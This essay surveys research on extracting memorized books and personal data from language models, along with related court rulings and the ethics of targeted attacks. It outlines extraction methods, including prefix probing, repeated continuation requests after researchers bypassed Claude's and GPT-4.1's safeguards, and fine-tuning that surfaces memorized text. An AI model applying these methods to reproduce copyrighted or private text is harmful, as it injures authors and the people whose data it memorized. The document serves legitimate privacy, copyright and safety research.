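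## Recovering a whole book

Researchers can score an attack on a published book exactly by comparing the model's output with a copy of the book, whereas they often can't tell whether an extracted access key is real. The potential harm is to the book's author and publisher. The relevant quantity in a copyright dispute is how much of one particular work a model can reproduce, and an average over all its training data is a poor measure of that.

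### Books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. They picked half at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors suing Meta.

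They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, called the suffix. If that probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries on average, the suffix counted as extractable. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable suffix.

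For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable, and coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and still 43% when counting only suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time. Coverage was below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for one from Alibaba.

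These figures depend on how much text the model receives. Llama's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prefixes were lengthened from 50 to 800 tokens. Longer prefixes did not have this effect on a novel published after Llama's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix in that novel had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. The high scores for older books are therefore good evidence of memorization.

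Even when coverage is high, extracting a book this way requires already having at least half of its text to use as prefixes. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the Harry Potter novel. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a few words from the first line and used beam search to continue, 50 tokens at a time, from the model's own output. After that, they added only a numbered chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

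### Four commercial models

Llama 3.1 70B, in the version they used, continues whatever text it receives. Companies train their commercial chatbots to refuse some requests, and may also filter the output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether they could still extract long passages from four such models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. All four are older than the strongest models now in use. They tried 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, and chose most of the 13 because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so we can infer little about a typical book from the results.

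Each attempt had two stages. The researchers first gave the model the beginning of a short passage, the book's first sentence or two, and asked for the rest. They went on to the second stage only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the missing part in one unbroken run. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. In the short-passage benchmarks, by contrast, every test starts with a new excerpt from the original text. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

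The output can contain repeated passages, invented scenes and small slips, so a simple test for an exact match would fail. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured near-verbatim recall:

1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then search for further runs before and after it, keeping them in order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most 2 unmatched words separate them in each text and the two gaps differ by at most 1 word. Then drop anything with fewer than 20 matching words.
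3. Join what is left if the gaps are at most 10 words and differ by at most 3. Then drop anything with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words that remain and divide by the number of words in the book.

Suppose that an invented story, "The Ferryman of Osmer Quay", is 1,000 words long, and that a model's output shares five runs of words with it:

| Run | Matching words | Gap since the previous run, in the story and in the output | Result |
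|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | – | Kept |
| B | 45 | 1 and 1 | Joins A in step 2 |
| C | 60 | 6 and 8 | Joins A and B in step 3 |
| D | 80 | 300 and 250 | Dropped in step 3 |
| E | 8 | 40 and 55 | Dropped in step 2 |

Near-verbatim recall is (70 + 45 + 60) / 1,000, or 17.5%. The five runs contain 263 words, so the measure leaves out a third of the matching text. Ahmed and colleagues accept this loss to avoid counting chance matches. For the same reason, they exclude gaps inside a joined block and passages that appear in the wrong order.

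These are the best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

The table is not a ranking of how much the models have memorized, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers extracted more from it when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, but they also had to supply more of the book's text.

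Most experiments on the 11 in-copyright books gave a recall of 10% or less. Claude was the exception, reproducing more than 94% of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers released the full output only for the two public-domain books. Because *A Game of Thrones* is long, Grok 3's recall of 1.3% still amounted to about 3,700 words.

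As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, after all four models had been trained. Every model failed at the first stage, evidently unable to continue an opening it had never seen. Because no attempt reached the second stage, the control did not test the recall measure on a long output. Chance is still unlikely to explain blocks of thousands of words.

The measure also doesn't count close imitation. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, yet it wrote a scene with the same characters and much the same events as the book's opening. Copyright can cover more than word-for-word copying, so an output may still infringe when recall is zero.

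### Fine-tuning on other books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of individual copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand detailed plot summaries into full text, then gave the models summaries of passages from other books. They tested 81 books by 47 authors. Models trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors, including single runs of over 460 words.

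The 85–90% figure comes from a much looser measure than Claude's 95.8%. Liu and colleagues drew 100 samples for every passage, counted any run of at least five words that matched anywhere in the book, and pooled the results. They removed phrases that already appeared in the summary. For models fine-tuned on Murakami, average coverage was 48.5%, but about three quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words covered only about 3% of an average book. They covered far more of some books, including 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output.

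Short matches can also occur by chance. When the researchers scored a fine-tuned model's output for one book against an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1%. This baseline may be too low, because text that follows a book's plot and uses its characters' names should share more short phrases with that book than with an unrelated one. Books published after the models were trained, and summarized in the same way, would be a closer control. The long runs are better evidence of memorization than the overall percentage.

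Two further experiments suggest that the fine-tuning brought out text the models had already memorized. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are probably in the original training data, worked about as well for extracting *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. In tests of Llama 3.1 405B, coverage was as much as 92% of a book for the base model, between 10.5% and 24.5% for the version trained to follow instructions, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after that version was fine-tuned on Murakami. Instruction training seems to have suppressed the memorized text without erasing it.

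Whether the models memorized the text from complete pirated books is less clear. Liu and colleagues point out that about 90% of the extracted runs longer than 150 words did not appear in two large web collections, and that 80 of the 81 books were in known pirate libraries. But when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of those runs were missing from the web collections. Many of them could therefore have come from copies scattered across the web.

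### What courts have concluded

Two European courts, ruling a week apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can itself be a copy. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London rejected the picture agency Getty Images' argument that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Permission to appeal the copyright ruling was granted in December 2025, according to the law firm CMS.

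On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized lyrics by nine well-known authors and that ChatGPT repeated large parts of them in reply to simple requests. The court essentially upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also found that the exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated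 analysis, did not apply.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could eventually go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de on a second victory for GEMA. In that second case, the same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs, and the judgment was also not final. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the judges heard some of the research on extraction and reasoned that if the original can be recovered from a model, the model must contain a copy. They compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an inexact version of a work in a form that nobody can read directly.

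Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, think the London court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies. That is possible, but the cases also involved different laws and types of model, and none of the extraction experiments on books shows what Stable Diffusion stored. Where a copy exists also affects which courts can act. If a model contains copies, offering it in another country could infringe copyright there, even if the developer trained it in a country that permits the copying.

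In US court cases, extraction evidence has mattered mainly because it was missing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that in June 2025 a California judge ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, meaning use permitted without a licence, but let claims over pirated copies proceed. Another judge ruled for Meta that month. Ahmed and colleagues note that, according to both judgments, the suing authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

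Such evidence would have helped some of those authors more than others. The results for *Sandman Slim* would hardly have helped Kadrey's case, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions, in which a few authors sue for all, a poor way to bring claims about memorization.

### Whether effort or circumvention matters

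Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude part of the novel's opening and got back more than 70,000 matching words. Bypassing a safeguard can't supply those words, so they must have come from the model. The fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion, because the models reproduced books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. An AI company could object that someone who bypasses a model's safeguards and sends hundreds of requests is responsible for the resulting copy. That objection is stronger against liability for the output than against the claim that the model contains the book.

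Even so, storing a copy is not necessarily unlawful. Cooper and colleagues think a company has a strong fair use argument if its model memorizes a book but produces only non-infringing text. That argument is harder to make for an open model, because the developer gives the model itself to the public. They cautiously assume a million downloads, in which case Meta might have distributed a million copies of the Harry Potter novel. They see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they doubt that developers should have blanket protection, since training choices such as leaving duplicates in the data affect how much a model memorizes.

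The effort needed to extract text matters more when a court has to decide who made the copy in the output. Cooper and colleagues consider the case against the developer stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text than when a user, perhaps a claimant's lawyer, tries thousands of prompts to get one infringing answer. By that standard, GEMA's simple requests are better evidence against a company than the Claude result. The Gemini and Grok results fall in between, because the first request worked without any bypass, but the researchers still had to run an automated loop and search for effective settings.

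Cost is another reason to doubt the practical harm. Extracting the Harry Potter novel from Claude cost about $120, and Cooper and colleagues point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The argument is weaker for Gemini, which produced three quarters of the novel for less than the price of most paperbacks, though that figure covers only the successful run.

US courts may also ask whether the safeguards were good enough. When authors sued Google for scanning millions of books to build a search tool, they warned that hackers might steal the full texts. The court rejected this argument because Google's security was strong. Liu and colleagues argue that a company whose model has safeguards that fail easily could lose that advantage, and might have to keep improving them as attacks improve. Others reply that perfect safeguards may be impossible and that the law should expect only reasonable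 efforts. The Munich court was stricter. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, it acknowledged that removing memorized text from a model is difficult but still required the provider to prevent further infringements.

Courts have not always blamed the person who wrote the prompt. In the Getty case, Stable Diffusion had produced some images with Getty's watermarks, and the judge held its developer, Stability AI, responsible for the resulting trade mark infringement because the company controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*. That ruling concerned trade marks, so it does not settle who is responsible for copied text. In October 2025, a US judge let music publishers proceed with claims that Anthropic is liable for its users' infringement of song lyrics, because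 the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using its system to produce lyrics, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025).

Fine-tuning makes it harder to separate misuse from ordinary use. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching run longer than 26 words in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a company could say that its safeguards worked until the customer changed the model. But expanding a plot summary is a normal task for a writing assistant, and customers may not know that their fine-tuning has made the model reproduce memorized text. About 40% of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described. A novelist who fine-tuned such an assistant could publish another author's sentences without trying to extract anything.

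## Why some researchers refuse to run targeted attacks

Extracting private details from a model can harm people who have never published anything, whereas extracting a novel mainly harms people who chose to publish it. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 and those who studied the code model CodeParrot both ruled out targeted attacks for reasons like this. Both teams explained their decisions briefly, but their explanations differ.

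### Two refusals

Carlini and colleagues wanted to learn how language models memorize data in general, not to create an attack that real adversaries could use "to target specific users". They acknowledged that targeted attacks could do more harm than indiscriminate ones. Their concern was that anyone who read the paper could use the same method to find other people's details.

Yang and colleagues were more concerned with their own conduct. They wanted to understand memorization without exploiting sensitive information, so they avoided attacks that deliberately seek it. They also chose open models with public training data and noted that trying to extract data from a commercial model could break its terms of use.

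These reasons support different rules. Concern about the tool is a reason not to publish an effective way to look people up, even if the researchers tested it only on volunteers. Hunting for strangers' passwords raises the concern about conduct, even if the method is crude and everyone already knows it.

### The CodeParrot study

CodeParrot has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to write Python on about 50 gigabytes of public code. Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each, prompting the model with only the start-of-text marker. They counted code as memorized if at least six consecutive lines matched the training data exactly, including comments and spacing. About 57% of the outputs contained memorized code, and they found 40,125 distinct memorized snippets, the longest of which was 53 lines.

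To find out what the model had memorized, the researchers drew a random sample of 381 snippets, enough to estimate percentages to within about five points. Two of them sorted the sample into groups, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The resulting taxonomy has three categories and 14 subcategories. Documentation appeared in 277 snippets and working code in 239, since a snippet can belong to more than one category.

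They repeated the exercise with three other ways of starting the model, sorting 381 snippets each time:

| How the researchers started the model | Documentation | Licences and copyright notices (part of documentation) | Working code | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker only | 277 | 216 | 239 | 60 |
| Start marker, with a high temperature for the first tokens | 333 | 288 | 100 | 45 |
| First line of a function from an unseen file | 315 | 222 | 304 | 57 |
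| The memorized text that came up most often | 247 | 150 | 330 | 36 |

Prompting with the first line of a function, as a programmer might when asking for a completion, produced more memorized working code than prompting with the start marker. People can therefore receive such code through ordinary use, without an attack.

The researchers also ran detect-secrets, an open-source scanning program, over the 20,000 outputs that began with the start marker. After discarding local network addresses and email addresses containing the word "example", they found 25 network addresses, 914 email addresses and 25 keys that exactly matched the training data. One output contained a private key that might have given access to financial accounts, and another contained the login details for a network device. The researchers masked these values in print.

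The scan was partly inconsistent with their refusal because it was a deliberate search for sensitive information, although they searched text they already had and did not steer the model towards secrets. But without it, they could easily have missed the keys. If each of the 25 keys was in a different snippet, a random sample of 381 snippets would miss all of them about four times in five. The published results also have no subcategory for credentials. A representative sample gives a good picture of what a model usually memorizes, but it is unreliable for finding the rarest and most dangerous content.

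### The argument for abstaining

Neither team set out a full argument. One that draws on both of their reasons would run as follows:

1. Targeted attacks create a means of harming chosen people.
2. Researchers can understand memorization without them.
3. Publishing targeted attacks helps attackers more than defenders.
4. Researchers should therefore not develop or run them.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the results have no other use important enough to justify the risk. Someone could accept all three premises and still think a regulator needs to know whether a model will reveal a particular person's address.

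### Do targeted attacks create the danger?

The obvious objection is that untargeted attacks expose people too. Yang and colleagues targeted no one but still obtained 914 real email addresses, and the attack on GPT-2 extracted private people's contact details. Untargeted output can also harm people by mixing up facts about them. In one sample, GPT-2 wrote about a real murder but identified the killer as someone who had died in an unrelated nightclub shooting. Carlini and colleagues also found a memorized training example among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

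Defenders of the refusal can reply that untargeted attacks are of little use to a stalker who wants one woman's address. Researchers can also mask what they find, and readers of the paper don't learn how to look anyone up. This is a good reply to the charge that both kinds of attack are equally dangerous to a chosen person, but it doesn't make untargeted work harmless. A team that generates 20,000 outputs from public code can expect to find personal data, so it has to plan for that.

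The premise is also too broad, because many targeted attacks threaten no one. Under the common technical definition, getting a model to complete the second half of a software licence is a targeted attack. Most strangers would also struggle to use this kind of attack against a person, because they would need the words that came before the personal detail in the training data.

People close to the target are more likely to have those words. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours, who often know things that outsiders do not, among those who might try to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data. A former partner might have the first half of an email exchange and want the rest. The premise is therefore true for attacks on private details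 about identifiable people, and those attacks may suit the people who have a personal reason to use them.

### Are untargeted attacks enough to understand memorization?

Researchers have learned a great deal about memorization without looking for any particular person's data. Yang and colleagues obtained 26,420 distinct memorized snippets from CodeParrot and 16,966 from a version with 110 million parameters, using 20,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. They also found a strong correlation (0.80, where 1 is perfect) between how often a snippet occurred in the training data and how often the model produced it. These results support practical advice, such as removing duplicates before training.

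Untargeted attacks are much worse at showing what a model would reveal to someone who knows what to ask. For a detail to appear in untargeted output, the model must first write the words that lead up to it:

Pr(context and detail) = Pr(context) × Pr(detail | context)

Suppose a training document opens with 12 tokens that introduce the phone number of an invented person, Maren Oskwith, and that someone who prompts the model with those tokens would get the correct number nine times out of ten. If the model gives each of the 12 tokens a probability of 0.1, it will begin an untargeted output with all of them about once in a trillion tries. The chance of finding her number in 20,000 untargeted outputs is then about 1 in 55 million. Yang and colleagues generated 10 million outputs in their largest run, and even that many would give a chance of only about 1 in 110,000.

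The GPT-2 study contains a harmless example of the same effect. When Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with "3.14159", greedy decoding produced the first 25 digits of pi. When they put "pi is" in front, it produced the first 799. They concluded that their simple prompts had led them to vastly underestimate how much GPT-2 had memorized.

Average leakage rates hide individual risk in another way. If rᵢ is the chance that an attack recovers person i's details, the average over N people is

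average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

An average risk of 0.01% across 10,000 people could mean that everyone faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, or that an attacker is certain to recover one person's details and has no chance of recovering anyone else's. Real risks are very uneven. In Makhlouf and colleagues' Enron experiments, the models recovered often-repeated addresses far more readily than those that occurred once.

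Testing a random sample of people doesn't solve the problem. If an auditor tests 3,000 people and recovers nobody's details, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of people are exposed. In a training set that mentions 10 million people, almost 10,000 could still be exposed, and the auditor wouldn't know who they are.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Ethicist attack, defend targeted work much as the organizers of the extraction challenge do, arguing that it matters more and is easier to evaluate. The CodeParrot study supports the point about evaluation. Yang and colleagues had to split the training data into 53 parts and needed about an hour on a 48-core machine to check each batch of 20,000 outputs. For StarCoder, which trained on 3 terabytes of code, they gave up on this method and searched GitHub by hand for every line of the 100 top-ranked outputs.

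Known passages are a good choice because they make attacks easy to evaluate, but they need not contain anyone's private details. A public licence or an invented biography also has one correct ending. The claim that targeted extraction matters more can support either side, because if these attacks are more dangerous, developers have more reason to know about them and researchers have more reason to be careful about creating them.

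Researchers can study how models memorize without targeting real people. They need prompts that supply context, but they can often build those prompts around planted secrets. Finding out whether a finished model exposes a particular person, however, requires testing that person's data.

### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers can use a published method immediately, while a developer may have no quick fix. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) notes that, with current technology, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training. Fixing an open model also doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

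Researchers who publish such work know that others may misuse it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use Ethicist to extract private information, and they released its code. Yang and colleagues also released their code and asked that nobody use it for malicious purposes such as data extraction attacks. The request makes their intentions clear, but it won't stop anyone who wants to misuse the code.

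By contrast, Carlini and colleagues accepted that disclosing the weakness would let malicious people exploit it, but judged that the benefits outweighed the harm. Developers who believe their models memorize almost nothing have no reason to remove duplicates or filter out personal data. Zhang and colleagues similarly hope their attack will lead developers to examine models carefully before release and build better defences. CoSPED provides some evidence for this hope, since it needed a working attack to show that its own defence was effective.

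Withholding an attack method may also protect people less than it seems to. The EDPB observes that most documented techniques for identifying people in data need few resources and are becoming easier to use, and it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further. It encourages experts to develop and share scientific knowledge of these techniques. If attackers can work out a method themselves, withholding it mainly keeps developers from learning about it.

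None of these sources includes a count of the attacks that publication has enabled or prevented, so none shows that attackers gain more overall. Whether they do probably depends on what researchers publish. To use Ethicist, an attacker needs access to the model's parameters, thousands of passages from the training data and the real opening of the passage they want. A developer has all of these, while a stalker with a chatbot account usually has none. A program that takes a name and returns a home address would help attackers much more. Researchers could report that such a program works, and under what conditions, without releasing it. The premise that attackers gain more is plausible for ready-made tools of this kind but weak for most published research on extraction.

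### What regulators need to know

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to claim that a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB when such a claim would be justified. The answer came that December in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators have to assess each claim individually. For a model to be anonymous, two things must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used:

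- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model by reasonable means;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they intended to.

A low average cannot meet a standard that applies to every person. The EDPB repeats this point in its 2026 draft guidelines, under which a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. A technique for identifying people can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The guidelines also cover AI models. Someone might prompt a model with what they already know about an individual and learn something new. If the new information depends on that individual's data and could affect their rights or interests, the model fails one of the three tests for anonymity, and the developer must examine whether it can still count as anonymous. The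 EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

One example in the draft limits how widely this applies. Someone uses data about a large organization to estimate every employee's salary, but only one estimate is reliably correct, and they cannot tell which. The EDPB concludes that this technique is not effective enough to break anonymity. By the same reasoning, a model that gives 10,000 home addresses, only one of them real, might not expose the person who lives there. This holds only if the attacker cannot identify the real address. Confidence scores like those in the prefix attacks could let the attacker do so, and an attacker can check a phone number by calling it. A regulator would therefore want to know how well an attacker can recognize a correct answer, as well as how often the model gives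 one.

The EDPB also suggests a way to tell whether a correct answer depends on a person's data. The developer compares the answer from a model trained on the original dataset with the answer from one trained on a copy without that person's data. If the second model does equally well, the information came from general patterns, as when a model guesses an email address from an employer's usual format. For large language models, this would mean training a second model for each person, so in practice developers would have to leave out many people at once and compare them with the people kept in.

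Developers have to provide the evidence. The EDPB says that regulators should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests, and ideally check for reports on who ran them, when and how. The attacks to test for include membership inference, the repetition of training data and reconstruction. If a model passes, this shows only that it resists the attacks the developer tried. A developer who tests only untargeted attacks has therefore shown very little about what someone who knows a name and some context could extract. It is also unsafe to assume that nobody would bother to look up an obscure person, since the EDPB warns against relying on a supposed lack of motivation.

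This is a good case for some targeted testing, but it doesn't create a general duty to run it. The EDPB describes its list of evidence as neither mandatory nor complete, and the list applies only to developers who claim that their models are anonymous. A developer who accepts that a model contains personal data has to comply with data protection law in other ways. Regulators may also differ in what they demand. Euronews (2024) quoted an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, who warned that enforcement could be inconsistent because the opinion gives national authorities broad discretion.

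A defender of the refusal can accept all this and still argue that outside researchers should abstain. The developer already has the training data and can test for leaks without learning anything new about the people in it, while outsiders would be collecting strangers' details. The law also requires organizations that process personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest" to show that no less intrusive method would achieve their purpose, and the EDPB tells regulators to check this. If a researcher relying on that basis could answer the question with a planted secret, they would find it hard to justify extracting a real person's phone number.

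The weakness of this reply is that developers want to pass their own tests. They choose which attacks to try and how hard to try them, and regulators rely on independent research to know what a serious test looks like. The EDPB cites the GPT-2 attack and expects further research to help assess the remaining risk. Outside researchers can help a good deal by developing tests on invented data, which developers must then run on the real data. But they cannot plant invented secrets in a commercial model that is already trained, so to test one they need either the developer's cooperation or people who agree to be targets.

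### A volunteer, a hospital and a self-audit

Suppose Maren Oskwith lets researchers try to extract her phone number and address from an open model. Her consent removes most of the concern about their conduct, since they are seeking only what she has allowed. The concern about the tool remains, because a method that works on her may work on people who never agreed. Her consent also doesn't cover others whose details might come out with hers, such as a sister who shares the address. The researchers could reduce that risk by having a program compare the output with the details she gave them and delete everything else.

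Consent also has to cover what the model produces, which researchers often can't predict. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scientific research (2026) would allow "broad consent" to an area of research when its purposes are not fully known at the start, provided the researchers follow ethical standards. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, following such standards is one of the guidelines' six factors for deciding whether a project is genuine scientific research.

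Tests on volunteers could show that a leak is possible, but they would be a poor guide to how common leaks are. People who know their details are all over the web might be especially keen to take part, while someone hiding from a violent relative might not want to give researchers an address.

A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its patients' notes may want to know whether the model would reveal someone's diagnosis. The hospital already has the notes, so it would learn about the model from a successful attack without learning anything new about the patient. It also has the exact words that come before each diagnosis, which few attackers would have. A program could calculate the probability the model assigns to each true diagnosis and compare these scores with those for patients whose notes the hospital left out of training. Staff would see only which records had suspiciously high scores,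 and nobody would need to read the notes or publish the method.

None of the three premises is a good reason for the hospital to abstain. Refusing to test would leave its patients less safe, because models can memorize fine-tuning data very readily. A quick test with a few general prompts would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues describe how other researchers used simple templates on a version of BERT, an older language model, that had been trained on clinical notes, and mostly failed to extract health information. That result is little evidence of what an attacker who has part of a patient's record could extract. How much testing the hospital needs depends partly on who can use the model. The EDPB allows regulators to expect less of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, but a curious employee might still use the model to look for information about a neighbour's illness.

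In the last case, someone wants to know what a chatbot will reveal about them to strangers. The purpose of the check is to target one person, who is both the one asking and the one a leak might harm. Staufer and Morehouse's browser tool offers such checks, but a stalker could enter the name just as easily, and someone with a common name might receive a namesake's details.

A safer design would ask users to enter the detail they are worried about and tell them only whether the model seems to have memorized it. Someone who enters their own phone number already knows it, so the tool would not disclose it. But a stalker who knew everything except the last four digits could try all 10,000 possibilities. Allowing only five checks per target number across all users would cut the chance of success to 0.05%, though the operator would need to recognize guesses at the same number even when their last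 digits differ. This would protect people far better than asking users to promise that they are checking only themselves.

### The refusal that survives

The cases support a narrower refusal than either team's. Researchers should not try to extract private details they don't already have about identifiable people who have not agreed to it, if a less intrusive test would answer the same question. They should also not release a ready-made tool for looking up such details.

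This rule permits many targeted attacks. A researcher may prompt a model to complete public licences, extract planted secrets or test for a consenting volunteer's data, and a hospital may test for leaks of its own records. The rule also restricts some work that counts as untargeted. A team breaks it by generating text at random, finding a stranger's name and then prompting the model for that person's address, even though the team began without a target.

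The studies of GPT-2 and CodeParrot both comply. Carlini and colleagues completed known links from a public web page, but they were not looking for anyone's private details. The scan for secrets is harder to judge, because Yang and colleagues knew that it might find real people's data. But the scan served a purpose that their random sample could not, and they used it to count leaks, not to pursue the people concerned.

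The rule is hardest to apply when no safer test is available. Suppose a commercial chatbot seems to reveal the addresses of people who have fled abusive partners. Outside researchers cannot plant a secret in the finished model, and few of those at risk would volunteer. The developer could check its training data and report the results to a regulator without showing anyone an address. If it refuses, or tests only with general prompts, abstaining protects nobody, because an abusive partner can still ask the chatbot. Outside researchers would then have a reason to run the test themselves, preferably with a support organization that could recruit a few willing people and keep their addresses from the researchers.

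## Choosing and masking the data

Most researchers who extract memorized text prefer to test text that is already on the web. Carlini and colleagues gave an ethical reason for attacking GPT-2. The model and the sources of its training data were public, so anything they extracted would be public too. Nazare and colleagues similarly defend their work on translated prompts by saying they collected no new personal data, because the email addresses, phone numbers and usernames were already in the Pile and in the models' training data.

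### The public-data defence

The defence that the data is already public is stronger in some cases than in others. If a stranger can find a phone number with one web search, a researcher who gets the same number from a model has exposed very little. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from public web pages but never released it. Carlini and colleagues argue that anyone could in principle collect the same pages by following OpenAI's documented process. But hardly anyone looking for one person's number would gather 40 gigabytes of text to find it, whereas GPT-2 is free to download.

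Some of the text that GPT-2 reproduced was also no longer on the page it came from, and the researchers knew of it only because Google still held a cached copy. They warn that a model can become "an unintentional archive for removed data". Someone who takes down an old page has done what they can to make the information private again, but an extraction attack can still expose it.

Researchers don't always have the evidence to support the defence. Nazare and colleagues did not check whether the details they extracted were still online. The developers of the Llama and Qwen models in the study have not confirmed that they trained on those passages. The claim that the details were already in the training data is therefore certain only for the three older models, GPT-J and two versions of GPT-Neo.

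### Contextual integrity

The defence also treats privacy as secrecy. Carlini and colleagues discuss a broader view, contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. On this view, people share information in a particular setting and expect certain people to receive it for certain purposes. Moving it to a setting with different expectations violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

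The most sensitive result from GPT-2, one person's full contact details, fits this description. The person had put them online for a software project, presumably so that its users could get in touch, but GPT-2 reproduced them in text that had nothing to do with the project. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers one user's question with another user's phone number. They also count it as a violation when a model combines information about different people into a false claim. In one sample, GPT-2 began with the real biography of a pornography producer, then described an unrelated fashion model as a pornography actress.

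In another case, the links in their Reddit experiment came from a web page that someone had compiled to tag users who often posted on particular topics. Those users had posted in public, but not to be listed by their interests. The experiment recovered only links to discussions, so it did little to harm the users, but describing the source as "a public web page" makes it sound more innocuous than it was.

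Contextual integrity is more useful for comparing things researchers might do with the same data than for deciding whether information may leave its original setting at all. Applied to that broader question, it is open to the objection that it condemns too much. Search engines and journalists also move information out of its original setting, often with good reason, and nobody has a definitive list of what each setting allows. A programmer who posts a phone number on a project page, for example, probably expects search engines to index it. If researchers publish only a count of the phone numbers a model reproduces, readers learn nothing about any one person. Printing a number in a paper exposes it to an audience its owner never had in mind, so researchers need the owner's permission or a very good reason to do it.

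### The Enron emails

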